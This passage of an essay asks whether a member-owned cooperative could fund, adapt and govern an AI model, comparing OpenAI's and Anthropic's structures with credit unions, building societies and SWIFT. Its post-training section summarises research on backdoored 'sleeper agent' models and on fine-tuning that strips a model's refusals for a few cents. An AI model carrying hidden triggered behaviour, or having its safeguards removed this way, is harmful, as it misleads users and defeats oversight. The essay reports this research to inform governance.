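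A charter can also forbid particular actions, such as releasing a model that hasn't passed a named outside test. An auditor could check whether the developer had followed that rule, whereas a promise to benefit humanity would be hard to enforce, as Hart and Zingales say of company missions in general. Members could repeal the rule when it became inconvenient, unless the charter also required the public directors' consent to change it.

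After the failures among corporate credit unions, their regulator banned them in 2010 from buying private-label mortgage securities and introduced penalties that grow as an institution's capital shrinks. GAO found that among ordinary credit unions in trouble, those that survived were more likely to have faced such action early. It warned that capital can fall well after other signs of trouble appear, and recommended that the regulator consider additional triggers for action. The same reasoning suggests that limits on an AI developer should depend on what its models can do in tests, since harm to outsiders would appear later.

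A law has an advantage over a cooperative's own charter because it also binds competitors. Members who wanted fewer refusals couldn't get them by moving to a less careful developer under the same law. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell sharply at both cooperatives and other power companies, which suggests that a law that binds both kinds of company can work.

However, governments may be tempted to exempt cooperatives from such laws. State commissions regulate the prices of investor-owned utilities, but Smith writes that federal and state governments mostly leave electric cooperatives alone because they assume the cooperatives' members will supervise them. She wants members to use the conditions attached to cooperatives' tax exemption to make boards more accountable. A government that gave an AI cooperative a tax exemption or cheap computing could also require it to pass outside safety tests,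 including tests for harms that its members would never notice.

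## Could a cooperative pay for a frontier model, or do without one?

Cheap computing would be worth a lot to a cooperative, because computing is the biggest cost of developing a frontier model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, 2026, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Its third-quarter spending was 58% of revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

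A cooperative wouldn't have to match all of this, because the total covers several different things and it could do without some of them.

### What the money buys

The final training run is the one that produces the released model. People often quote its price as if it were the price of the model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate it from the number of calculations involved:

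cost = calculations needed / (calculations per chip-hour) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 5 × 10²⁴ calculations, similar in scale to the one behind the larger Apertus model, would take 5.6 million chip-hours if each chip worked at a quarter of its rated speed, or about 9 × 10¹⁷ calculations an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $11 million. Across the range of speeds and prices that Denain and Wu consider plausible, the cost would be between $6 million and $28 million. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

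Developers spend far more on research than on final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about 10% going to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. The share spent on final runs was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they went public. By these figures, their final runs cost roughly $30 million each year.

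Epoch AI has also broken down what the three companies in this table spent. The Anthropic figures come from press reports that predate its own accounts.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including all other costs | 48 | 72 |
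| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Serving customers has since become a smaller part of Anthropic's computing bill, taking less than a third of the $8.9 billion the company spent in the first half of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). So a cooperative that served a model without doing frontier research would avoid most of these costs.

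The computing bills above include the cost of data centres, usually as rent. A developer that builds its own one-gigawatt data centre instead pays about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate it, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Developers that rent still have to make very long commitments. By November, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026), which cites CNBC's coverage of the company's filing.

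MiniMax and Z.ai show that a developer can follow the frontier on a much smaller budget. At the rates in the table, MiniMax was spending about $420 million a year and Z.ai about $620 million. Denain and Wu suggest that followers can skip many experiments because the leaders already know what works, though they can't confirm this with data from only three companies. Some of the savings may also come from training on the output of other developers' models. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Commercial developers forbid this in their terms of service, so a cooperative that had to report to its members could hardly plan on it.

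### Forty million members

Suppose a cooperative wanted to raise $10 billion, which would cover about three months of Anthropic's computing. It could sell 40 million people a $250 share, roughly the price of a share in READ-COOP. Or it could charge members $20 a month. Then it would need

$10 billion / ($20 × 12) ≈ 42 million members

for a year, provided it spent nothing on running the service. If answering each member's questions cost $8 a month, it would need about 69 million.

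American credit unions took over a century to reach their combined 145 million members, and the cooperative would need more than a quarter as many. Its 40 million paying members would equal about 80% of the roughly 50 million paying subscribers OpenAI reported in February 2026. They would equal only about 3% of the 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT each week in September 2026, by OpenAI's count, but most of those people pay nothing.

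| What members would pay for | Cost | Members needed at $250 once | Members needed at $20 a month for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year at MiniMax's 2025 rate | $0.42 billion | 1.7 million | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic's computing in 2023 | $0.43 billion | 1.7 million | 1.8 million |
| A $10 billion fund | $10 billion | 40 million | 42 million |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion | 152 million | 158 million |
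| One year of Anthropic's computing at its late-2026 rate | $40 billion | 160 million | 167 million |

The first row looks possible, since Navy Federal, the largest American credit union, has many times 1.7 million members. But those members joined for a bank account that worked from the first day, while an AI cooperative's members would be paying for a model that didn't exist yet and would probably be behind the frontier when it was finished. A developer also has to spend the money again every year, and members would pay for a $250 share only once.

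The $10 billion is close to what Anthropic itself has used up of the money it raised. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion before listing its shares and still had $131 billion on hand. Customers had paid for most of the rest of its spending. So a cooperative that had started early, and found customers as fast as Anthropic did, might not have needed an impossible amount from its members. It would have needed 1.8 million members to cover the 2023 bill. A cooperative starting now would face a bill about ninety times as large, and Anthropic's spending is still growing about fourfold a year.

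The unspent $131 billion presumably also makes suppliers more willing to sign contracts worth hundreds of billions.

### Why members are a poor source of capital

Investors buy shares in a money-losing company because they expect the shares to rise in value. Shares in a cooperative normally don't, so a member who leaves gets back at most what she paid, however well the model has done.

This makes members reluctant to fund projects that take years to pay off. Suppose a cooperative asks each member for an extra $100 this year to build something that will cut her bill by $40 a year for the next five years. She saves $200 if she stays, but if she leaves after two years she saves only $80 and loses $20. A shareholder in the same position could sell her shares to someone who wanted the remaining $120 of savings. If most members expect to leave within two years, they will vote against the project,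 even though it would double the money of anyone who stayed. Economists call this the horizon problem. It should be worse for chatbot cooperatives than for farm cooperatives, because a chatbot user can switch in a minute, while a farmer can't easily move his land.

The cooperative might also have to refund members who leave. If a rival released a better model and one in ten of the 40 million members left, the cooperative would owe them $1 billion, which it would already have spent on training. International accounting rules count a cooperative's shares as debt if members can insist on a refund, and lenders will too. Many cooperatives therefore let the board refuse or postpone refunds, but that makes the shares less attractive to buy.

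A cooperative's voting rules are a smaller obstacle to raising money than one might expect. In a typical cooperative, a person who put in $1 billion would have the same vote as someone who put in $250, but Anthropic's investors have accepted a similar limit on their control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects the majority of the board. Some large business partners hold non-voting shares. Anthropic's IPO still raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A cooperative would need about 325 million members putting in $250 each to raise that much.

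Investors will evidently pay for shares that give them little control, as long as the shares can gain value. A cooperative could sell outsiders non-voting shares that pay a return, but it would risk giving them influence through means other than votes.

A cooperative could instead borrow, but lenders want collateral they can sell if the borrower defaults. A model's weights are poor collateral because a better model may come out within months. Chips are better, though they also lose value quickly. Even Anthropic, with $17 billion of quarterly revenue, has relied on its suppliers for financial support. Dina reports that its chip supplier Broadcom is backing a $63 billion chip deal. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists up to $42 billion of financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

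In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. That is probably right for a company like Anthropic. Google and Amazon own part of it, rent it computers and buy its models, so they have several ways to be repaid. Broadcom mainly wants to sell chips, and it might sell them on credit to a cooperative too, if the cooperative could show that its members would still be paying in five years.

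### Power lines, village banks and payment messages

Cooperatives have paid for expensive things before. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had mains electricity, because power companies didn't think it worth stringing lines to scattered houses. Farmers formed cooperatives, typically paying $5 each to join, and the federal government lent nearly all the rest. From 1944 the interest rate was 2%, over as long as 35 years. The yearly payment on a loan of size L at interest rate r over n years is

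payment = L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

so a cooperative that borrowed $1 million on those terms owed about $40,000 a year.

The cooperatives that built power stations also needed buyers. Local cooperatives signed decades-long contracts to buy nearly all their electricity from them, which gave lenders an income they could count on. Leaving early was expensive. Kit Carson, a local cooperative in New Mexico, paid $37 million in 2016 to leave its contract with its supplier, Tri-State.

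The government could lend to an AI cooperative on equally generous terms, but this would help less than it does with power lines. Epoch AI's model of a large data centre spreads the cost of servers over their short working lives, giving a yearly charge of 24% of their price, or $240 million on $1 billion of servers. If servers last five years, a 2% loan would reduce that to about $212 million. The interest rate makes little difference when almost everything has to be repaid within five years, whereas a power line lasts long enough to be paid for with a 35-year loan.

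A federal guarantee might still determine whether the cooperative could borrow at all. Captive customers would be harder to reproduce than the guarantee, because people who want a chatbot can choose among several suppliers, while farmers had no other supplier.

Large cooperative banks built up their capital slowly. Rabobank in the Netherlands grew out of village credit cooperatives of the 1890s and now has tens of billions of euros in capital, most of it retained profit. It also sells investors certificates that pay a return but carry no vote. If an AI cooperative made a surplus of $50 million in its first year and the surplus grew by 10% a year, it would take 32 years to accumulate $10 billion. It would also find borrowing harder than a bank does, because a bank lends its depositors' money against houses and farms, while a failed training run leaves nothing to repossess.

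SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions, looks more promising. A group of 239 banks in 15 countries founded it in 1973 as a cooperative under Belgian law. It periodically reallocates its shares according to how much each member uses the network, so the banks that benefit most put in the most capital. SWIFT also costs far less to run than an AI developer like Anthropic, which would spend SWIFT's annual revenue of roughly a billion euros on computing in about ten days.

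Banks stay with SWIFT because other banks use it. An AI model works just as well for a firm whose competitors use a different one, so an AI cooperative would have to keep its members through the quality or price of its model.

| Condition | Who had it | Could an AI cooperative have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap government loans | Rural electric cooperatives | Perhaps, but they save little on equipment that wears out in five years |
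| Customers committed for decades | Rural electric cooperatives | For a few years, if the members are institutions |
| Generations of retained profit | Cooperative banks | Not in time to catch the frontier |
| Members who need to be on the same network | SWIFT | Mostly not |
| Business members who pay in according to use | SWIFT | Yes |

Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers, in the last row, are the best hope for a large cooperative. Split among them, $10 billion is about $840,000 each. Plenty of them could afford that, and they could sign five-year contracts, which households rarely would. They have little reason to form a cooperative while several developers compete for their business. They would have more reason if they came to depend on one supplier, as the banks that bought Visa did.

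Schneider's *An inference cooperative for academic AI* proposes that universities jointly own a service offering open-weight models, with settings that encourage students to work through a problem instead of copying the answer. The cooperative would rent computers at first and buy data centres later. Epoch AI estimates the full cost of a data centre at about $8.5 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, fifty megawatts would cost $425 million a year, or $425,000 each for a thousand universities, though a small site would probably cost somewhat more per megawatt.

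That would be a large service by academic standards, but only a twentieth the size of one frontier-scale site. Schneider doesn't intend it to train models from scratch. He thinks its cost per user could match what universities now pay Anthropic and OpenAI, but he had AI tools produce the financial models and admits he "cannot fully stand behind" them.

### Adapting somebody else's model

In post-training, a developer decides whether to reward a model for heart reactions, return visits or following a written charter. This stage costs much less than pretraining, so a cooperative could download an open-weight model and do its own post-training, the part its members care about most.

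Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 Think by giving an existing model another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips. That is about 113,000 chip-hours, or $226,000 at $2 per chip-hour. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000. Both figures leave out failed attempts, and neither developer was training a model to give advice about family quarrels, but the figures give a rough idea of the cost.

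A rough yearly budget for a cooperative might look like this. The staffing is a guess, and the training figure assumes that experiments cost nine times as much as the final run, as they did at OpenAI in 2024.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ten times one $226,000 run | $2.3 million |
| Human ratings | As many comparisons as Meta's Community Alignment data, at three minutes each and $28 an hour | $0.3 million |
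| Staff | 20 people at $300,000 each, including overheads | $6.0 million |
| Total | | $8.6 million |

If members paid $20 a month and half of that went on answering their questions, the cooperative would need about 72,000 members. Two average American credit unions together have nearly that many. Most of the rest of the money would go to staff, and staff costs were also where the New York drivers' cooperative's trouble started.

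A smaller group would struggle for a different reason. A company that runs a standard open-weight model can share one set of chips among thousands of customers, but a cooperative with its own version may have to keep chips running for itself alone. A server with eight chips, at $2 per chip per hour, costs about $140,000 a year, or $2,800 for each of 50 members. The cost can be lower if the cooperative stores its changes to the model in a small add-on file, which lets it share a server with other customers. Even so, it isn't surprising that the Inference Cooperative chooses among existing models and doesn't train them.

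A cooperative that runs its own model may also be liable for what the model tells people, including a person thinking about suicide, and the table doesn't include that cost. Schneider raises this in response to comments on his proposal and suggests that the cooperative might have to restrict its service to approved uses.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best commercial ones, so a cooperative that relied on one would have a somewhat worse model. That lag matters little for some uses and a good deal for others. Programmers notice small differences between models and switch suppliers over them, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2. A woman asking about her sister's birthday dinner would probably gain less from six months of progress than from a model that didn't automatically take her side.

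A cooperative would also save money by staying behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of those rates, a cooperative that accepted the performance of six months ago would pay a third of what it cost then. It could spend part of the saving on a frontier model for the few questions from members that needed one, though it would have no say in how that model behaved.

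### How far post-training can change a model

Some of a model's behaviour is easy to change. Sentient made Meta's Llama models favour libertarian views, and the public constitution that Anthropic tested in 2023 made a model less socially biased. In February 2025, Perplexity, an AI search company, made a harder change to R1, which DeepSeek had trained to avoid or deflect questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Perplexity had experts list about 300 such topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and post-trained the model to answer. It reported that the new version, R1 1776, answered such questions and reasoned about as well as the original.

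Some of the old behaviour remained, however. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for subjects that models refuse to discuss. A 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 resisted censorship at full precision, but when they ran it in compressed form, some of the refusals that matched the Chinese government's positions came back. Operators often compress models this way to save memory, so a cooperative would need to test the exact version its members use.

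A developer may also have deliberately hidden a behaviour in its model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which lasted longest in the largest models. A cooperative therefore couldn't rely on its own post-training to remove a hidden behaviour it hadn't found. The study isn't evidence that any released model contains one, because the researchers put the behaviour there themselves.

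Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways nobody intends. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to refuse harmful requests by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Training on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened its refusals, though by less. A cooperative that trained a model to be warmer, or to stop lecturing people about their diets, might unknowingly make it more useful to scammers. Outside safety tests would therefore have to cover adapted models as well as new ones.

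Flattery probably falls in the middle. On relationship questions, it roughly halved between two Claude models, but Anthropic controlled every stage of their training. A cooperative would start from a model whose developer may have spent months rewarding answers based on people's first impressions, and would have to undo this with far fewer examples. It could check its progress cheaply with the test that uses both sisters' accounts of the dinner.

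Post-training is least effective at adding knowledge that pretraining left out. It can train a model not to guess about Romansh grammar, but teaching the model a language that barely appears in its training data is expensive. A cooperative of Māori speakers or historians of German court records may have to do some pretraining of its own. So would a cooperative whose members objected to the books in the original training data.

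A model can also inherit behaviour from another company's model. Denain and Wu mention a test in which GLM-5, from Z.ai, often said that it was Claude. They treat this as very weak evidence that Z.ai trained on Claude's replies, since the web is full of AI-written text. But if a developer did train on replies from another company's model, a cooperative adapting the developer's model would inherit some of the other company's decisions about tone and helpfulness.

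### Depending on Chinese weights

An American cooperative that wanted the best open-weight model in late 2026 would most likely choose a Chinese one, as many investor-owned companies had. A 20 November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among them, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs accepted that the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise, but called the trend a security risk that would take years to reverse. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

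This was a recommendation, not a law, and its effect would depend on who the members were. A chatbot for ordinary households might be unaffected. Universities do a lot of research under federal contracts, so many members of Schneider's cooperative could be barred from using its best model for that work. Credit unions might face the same restriction if Congress counted finance as sensitive infrastructure. Universities and credit unions are the institutional members an AI cooperative would most want, because they can sign long contracts.

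What Hubinger and colleagues found about hidden behaviour gives the concern some basis. But an American developer could hide something too, and outsiders can at least test open weights as often as they like. Running a downloaded model on the cooperative's own computers also keeps members' conversations away from its developer. The larger practical risk may be losing access to new models. No one can take back a downloaded model, but a Chinese developer could keep its next one closed, by choice or on Beijing's orders, and the cooperative would then fall further behind every month.

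The chairs also recommended building up American open models, which would help cooperatives more than most, since they can't afford to pretrain their own. Some non-Chinese open models already exist, including Olmo from the US, Apertus from Switzerland and OpenAI's open-weight models. A ban would also have to define a Chinese model. The Apertus team trained partly on replies from Alibaba's Qwen, so a ban that extended to models trained on a Chinese model's output could exclude a Swiss public model.

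A cooperative can limit the damage by keeping its members' ratings, written rules and tests, and applying them to another base model that it can lawfully use. On the figures above, the new training run would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, so the main loss would be whatever the Chinese model did better than its replacement.

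## Does members' or nonprofit control survive outside money?

A cooperative could sell investors non-voting shares and keep formal control of its model. But investors who had put in billions might still get their way, for example by threatening to withhold more funding. No AI cooperative has raised enough money to test this. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to limit investors' power while raising very large sums, and many older member-owned firms have faced similar pressure.

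### OpenAI gives up its cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, so that it could take investment. The subsidiary capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board but offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

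OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but most of the company's value lay in staff who could leave. A law firm's review later concluded that the board had not acted over product safety or finances, so this wasn't a case of investors blocking a safer model. A cooperative could still face the same threat if its members voted for something its engineers disliked and a rich company offered to hire all the engineers.

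SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, later approved $22.5 billion for OpenAI on condition that it complete its restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's control altogether, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation* describes the resulting structure as a hybrid.

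In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest.

To see what the Foundation gave up, let V be everything the company eventually pays its owners, and K the most that capped investors could have received. In simplified form,

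Foundation's share with the cap = V − K (or zero, if that is negative)

Foundation's share now = 0.26 × V

Suppose K was $1 trillion, an invented figure. If the company paid out $500 billion, the Foundation would get nothing under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. It would get the same amount under either at a payout of about $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, it would get $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The Foundation also has a warrant that brings it more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap in the $5 trillion case. So the new terms are better for the Foundation unless OpenAI becomes one of the richest organisations in history, which is the case the cap was meant for.

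### What the Foundation can still do

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI promised in return for the state not objecting. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself, and in most cases to issue new shares that vote on directors. A Foundation committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

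On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is unusually strong, but it would cover flattery only if OpenAI treated flattery as a safety problem. The directors can consider profit when they discuss how much weight to give return visits in training.

The Foundation and the company also have mostly the same directors. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on both boards. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends company board meetings without a vote. A second director was due to leave the company's board within a year and remain on the Foundation's. OpenAI's chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit remained in control. That is legally correct, but to overrule the company's board, the Foundation would need votes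 from directors who also sit on that board.

The Foundation's board could also give up the special shares that carry these powers. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to weaker rights for those shares. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but not an automatic veto.

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed the charitable purpose he had funded. A federal judge refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring before trial, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. The suit didn't stop OpenAI from preparing to list its shares. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company filed confidential paperwork in June 2026 but had not settled on a date for the listing, partly because some of its plans would be easier as a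 private company.

It's hard to connect any of this to how OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI has published nothing that links a change in training to the new structure. Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team there, resigned six months after the board crisis and said that safety had come second to products, but he didn't describe a change in training rewards. ChatGPT began carrying advertisements about three months after the restructuring, but free users were expensive to serve under either structure. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users came six months before the restructuring, when the profit cap was still in place.

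### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic has always been a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to choose a growing share of the board. Before listing on the stock market in November 2026, it gave its founders a special share. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains who now elects whom.

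| Holder | Share class | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share | Elects four of the seven directors |
| The seven founders, jointly | One Class F share | 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the other three directors |
| Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | Class A | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | Class N | No general vote |
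| Employees | Class E | Votes on a few limited matters |

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but neither votes on general matters.

This blocks the kind of takeover that drives what Hart and Zingales call amoral drift. A bidder who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still lose every general vote to the founders and would have no say over the trust's four seats.

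The trust has less power than its four board seats suggest. In early October, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one seat had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie. The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They could replace directors who let Claude become flattering, but they couldn't order a change to the rewards used to train it.

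The trustees are also not entirely separate from the company. They choose their own successors, but first give notice to a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Kahn (*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026) reports that one trustee left in August to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who hoped for such a job might hesitate to criticise the people offering it, though there's no sign that this happened here.

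Under the 2023 terms in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would grow over time. The trust agreement was still unpublished in October 2026, so loops could only presume that shareholders kept some such power. Mowshowitz reads the later stock market filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would make insiders a bigger threat to the trustees than outside investors.

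Public investors would gain some influence if the founders left. The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share lapses once their joint company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also switch to staggered three-year terms, so shareholders couldn't replace all three at once.

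All this seems to have cost Anthropic little. The listing raised nearly $120 billion, including a private sale and the extra shares that banks took up, and Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors might have paid more for shares with real votes. They were also buying into a company whose revenue had grown enormously, and a cooperative with no revenue couldn't expect investors to be as tolerant of weak voting rights.

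Google, AMD and Broadcom bought non-voting shares in Anthropic's private sale, and they also have leverage because they supply it with chips or computing. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses rent, but that this doesn't show any supplier has used these rights to press for anything. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion under its commitments in the year to September 2027. Its $117 billion in new money puts it in a strong position to refuse unwelcome requests, unlike a cooperative that had borrowed its chips and was short of cash.

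There is no documented change in Claude under the new structure. A week after the listing, Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, found no announced change to prices or usage limits. He also reports that, in their letter to investors, the founders repeated the promise to keep Claude free of advertising. A few weeks is far too short to judge the structure's effect. The trust also predates the listing, and Anthropic was already training Claude against a written constitution, so even good behaviour in future may have little to do with the new shares.

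Neither company's structure gives users a vote. Anthropic's limits investors' control by giving power to seven founders and a few trustees, who may or may not have good judgement about what users need.

### Why members voted to sell

Outside money can also end member control with the members' enthusiastic consent. British building societies are member-owned institutions that take savings and lend for homes. The Building Societies Act of 1986 let them become shareholder-owned companies if their members agreed, a change known as demutualisation. Abbey National was the first to convert, in 1989, and gave each member 100 free shares worth £130 at the offer price. When Halifax converted in 1997, most of its millions of members received at least 200 shares, worth more than £1,400.

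Managers argued that shareholders' capital would let the societies grow and offer more services. Members mostly saw free money. Converting was the only way they could take a share of the reserves that earlier generations of savers and borrowers had built up. If conversion cost a Halifax member £50 a year in worse interest rates, the £1,400 would cover the loss for 28 years, so most members who thought only of themselves would vote yes. Outsiders, whom the press called carpetbaggers, opened accounts at societies that might convert next, hoping for a payout.

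By 2000, ten large societies had converted into companies or sold themselves to banks. None was still an independent company by early 2009. Banks bought eight, and the government nationalised the other two, Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley, during the financial crisis.

Later customers seem to have been worse off. In a 2005 study in the *Journal of Banking & Finance*, the economist Shelagh Heffernan found that converted societies tended to pay savers less and charge borrowers more than they would have as mutuals. The theory of ownership predicts this, since the new shareholders expected a return from the same customers.

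After converting, Northern Rock also offered loans of up to 125% of a home's value. The economist Hyun Song Shin (2009) reports that its assets grew from £17 billion to £114 billion in nine years, and that ordinary savers supplied only 23% of its funding by mid-2007. Building societies couldn't have funded themselves this way, because the law made them raise at least half their funds from members. That law, rather than members' votes, may have protected them from the worst trouble, though the Dunfermline, which had stayed mutual, failed in 2009 after lending heavily on commercial property.

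Members can also lose control without voting for it. The Co-operative Bank belonged to a British consumer cooperative until 2013, when the bank discovered it was £1.5 billion short of capital. The cooperative couldn't fill the gap alone, so bondholders, including hedge funds, took 70% of the bank in exchange for what it owed them. A building society bought the bank in 2025. Creditors could take control of an AI cooperative in the same way if it borrowed to train a model that turned out to be disappointing.

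### Mastercard and Visa

The banks that owned Mastercard and Visa gave up control to reduce their antitrust risk. Merchants and American competition authorities had accused them of using the networks to fix fees and exclude rivals. Listing the networks as separate companies helped the banks argue that they were no longer setting prices together. Mastercard raised $2.4 billion in 2006 and Visa nearly $18 billion in 2008, much of which went to the banks. Visa also set aside $3 billion for lawsuits. The banks deliberately took shares with little or no vote, whereas in most companies new investors accept the weak votes.

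The former owners therefore gained cash, valuable shares and some legal protection. The effect on merchants is less clear. In the United States, card fees were already rising before the listings, and Congress ordered a cap on debit card fees in 2010, so comparing fees before and after the listings shows little about the effect of the listings themselves.

Europe offers a slightly better test, because banks there still owned Visa Europe until the listed American company bought it in 2016. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator found in 2025 that Visa's network fees had since risen by at least a quarter after inflation, without a matching improvement in service. But Mastercard, which was listed throughout, had raised its fees by a similar amount. Merchants could hardly refuse either company's cards, which probably explains the increases better than Visa Europe's change of owner does.

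Members of a successful AI cooperative would be far more tempted to give up member ownership than Halifax's members were. If a cooperative with 40 million members became worth as much as Anthropic was when it listed, each member's share would be worth $37,500. Even if investors then charged every member an extra $20 a month, the higher bills would take 156 years to use up that money.

### Locks on the door

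*Beyond Ethical AI*, an article that the Platform Cooperativism Consortium (2026) listed as reading for a talk, argues that community-owned AI can stay democratic only if changes to finance, governance and infrastructure protect it from corporate capture. Lawyers have devised several financial protections, and most have had some use in practice.

| Protection | Example | Money raised | Has it held? |
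|---|---|---|---|
| Shares with little or no vote | Anthropic | Nearly $120 billion in its listing | Yes, but for only a few weeks as a listed company |
| Cap on investors' returns | OpenAI, 2019–2025 | More than $13 billion from Microsoft alone | No |
| Capped payments and one vote per investor | Nationwide Building Society, since 2013 | £550 million in the first sale | Yes |
| Reserves that members cannot divide | Italian cooperatives | Mostly retained profit | Largely |
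| Windfalls go to charity | Nationwide, since 1997 | None directly | Yes |

A cap on returns deters investors most when they expect very high growth, because it rules out the outcomes they are hoping for. OpenAI's cap lasted six years. Britain also loosened a milder cap, on community interest companies, a legal form for social businesses. The law still limits their total dividends to 35% of available profits, but in 2014 the government removed a separate limit on the return on each share because it was putting investors off.

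Nationwide, the largest building society, shows that capping investors' returns can work for a steadier business. In 2013 it sold investors a special kind of share with a capped yearly payment. Each holder gets one vote, like any other member, however many shares they buy. Nationwide has typically paid £10.25 a year on each £100 share, which is expensive for a mutual with plenty of savers' money. Investors accepted the cap because they could count on the payments. An AI developer that might lose billions next year can't offer them similarly dependable payments.

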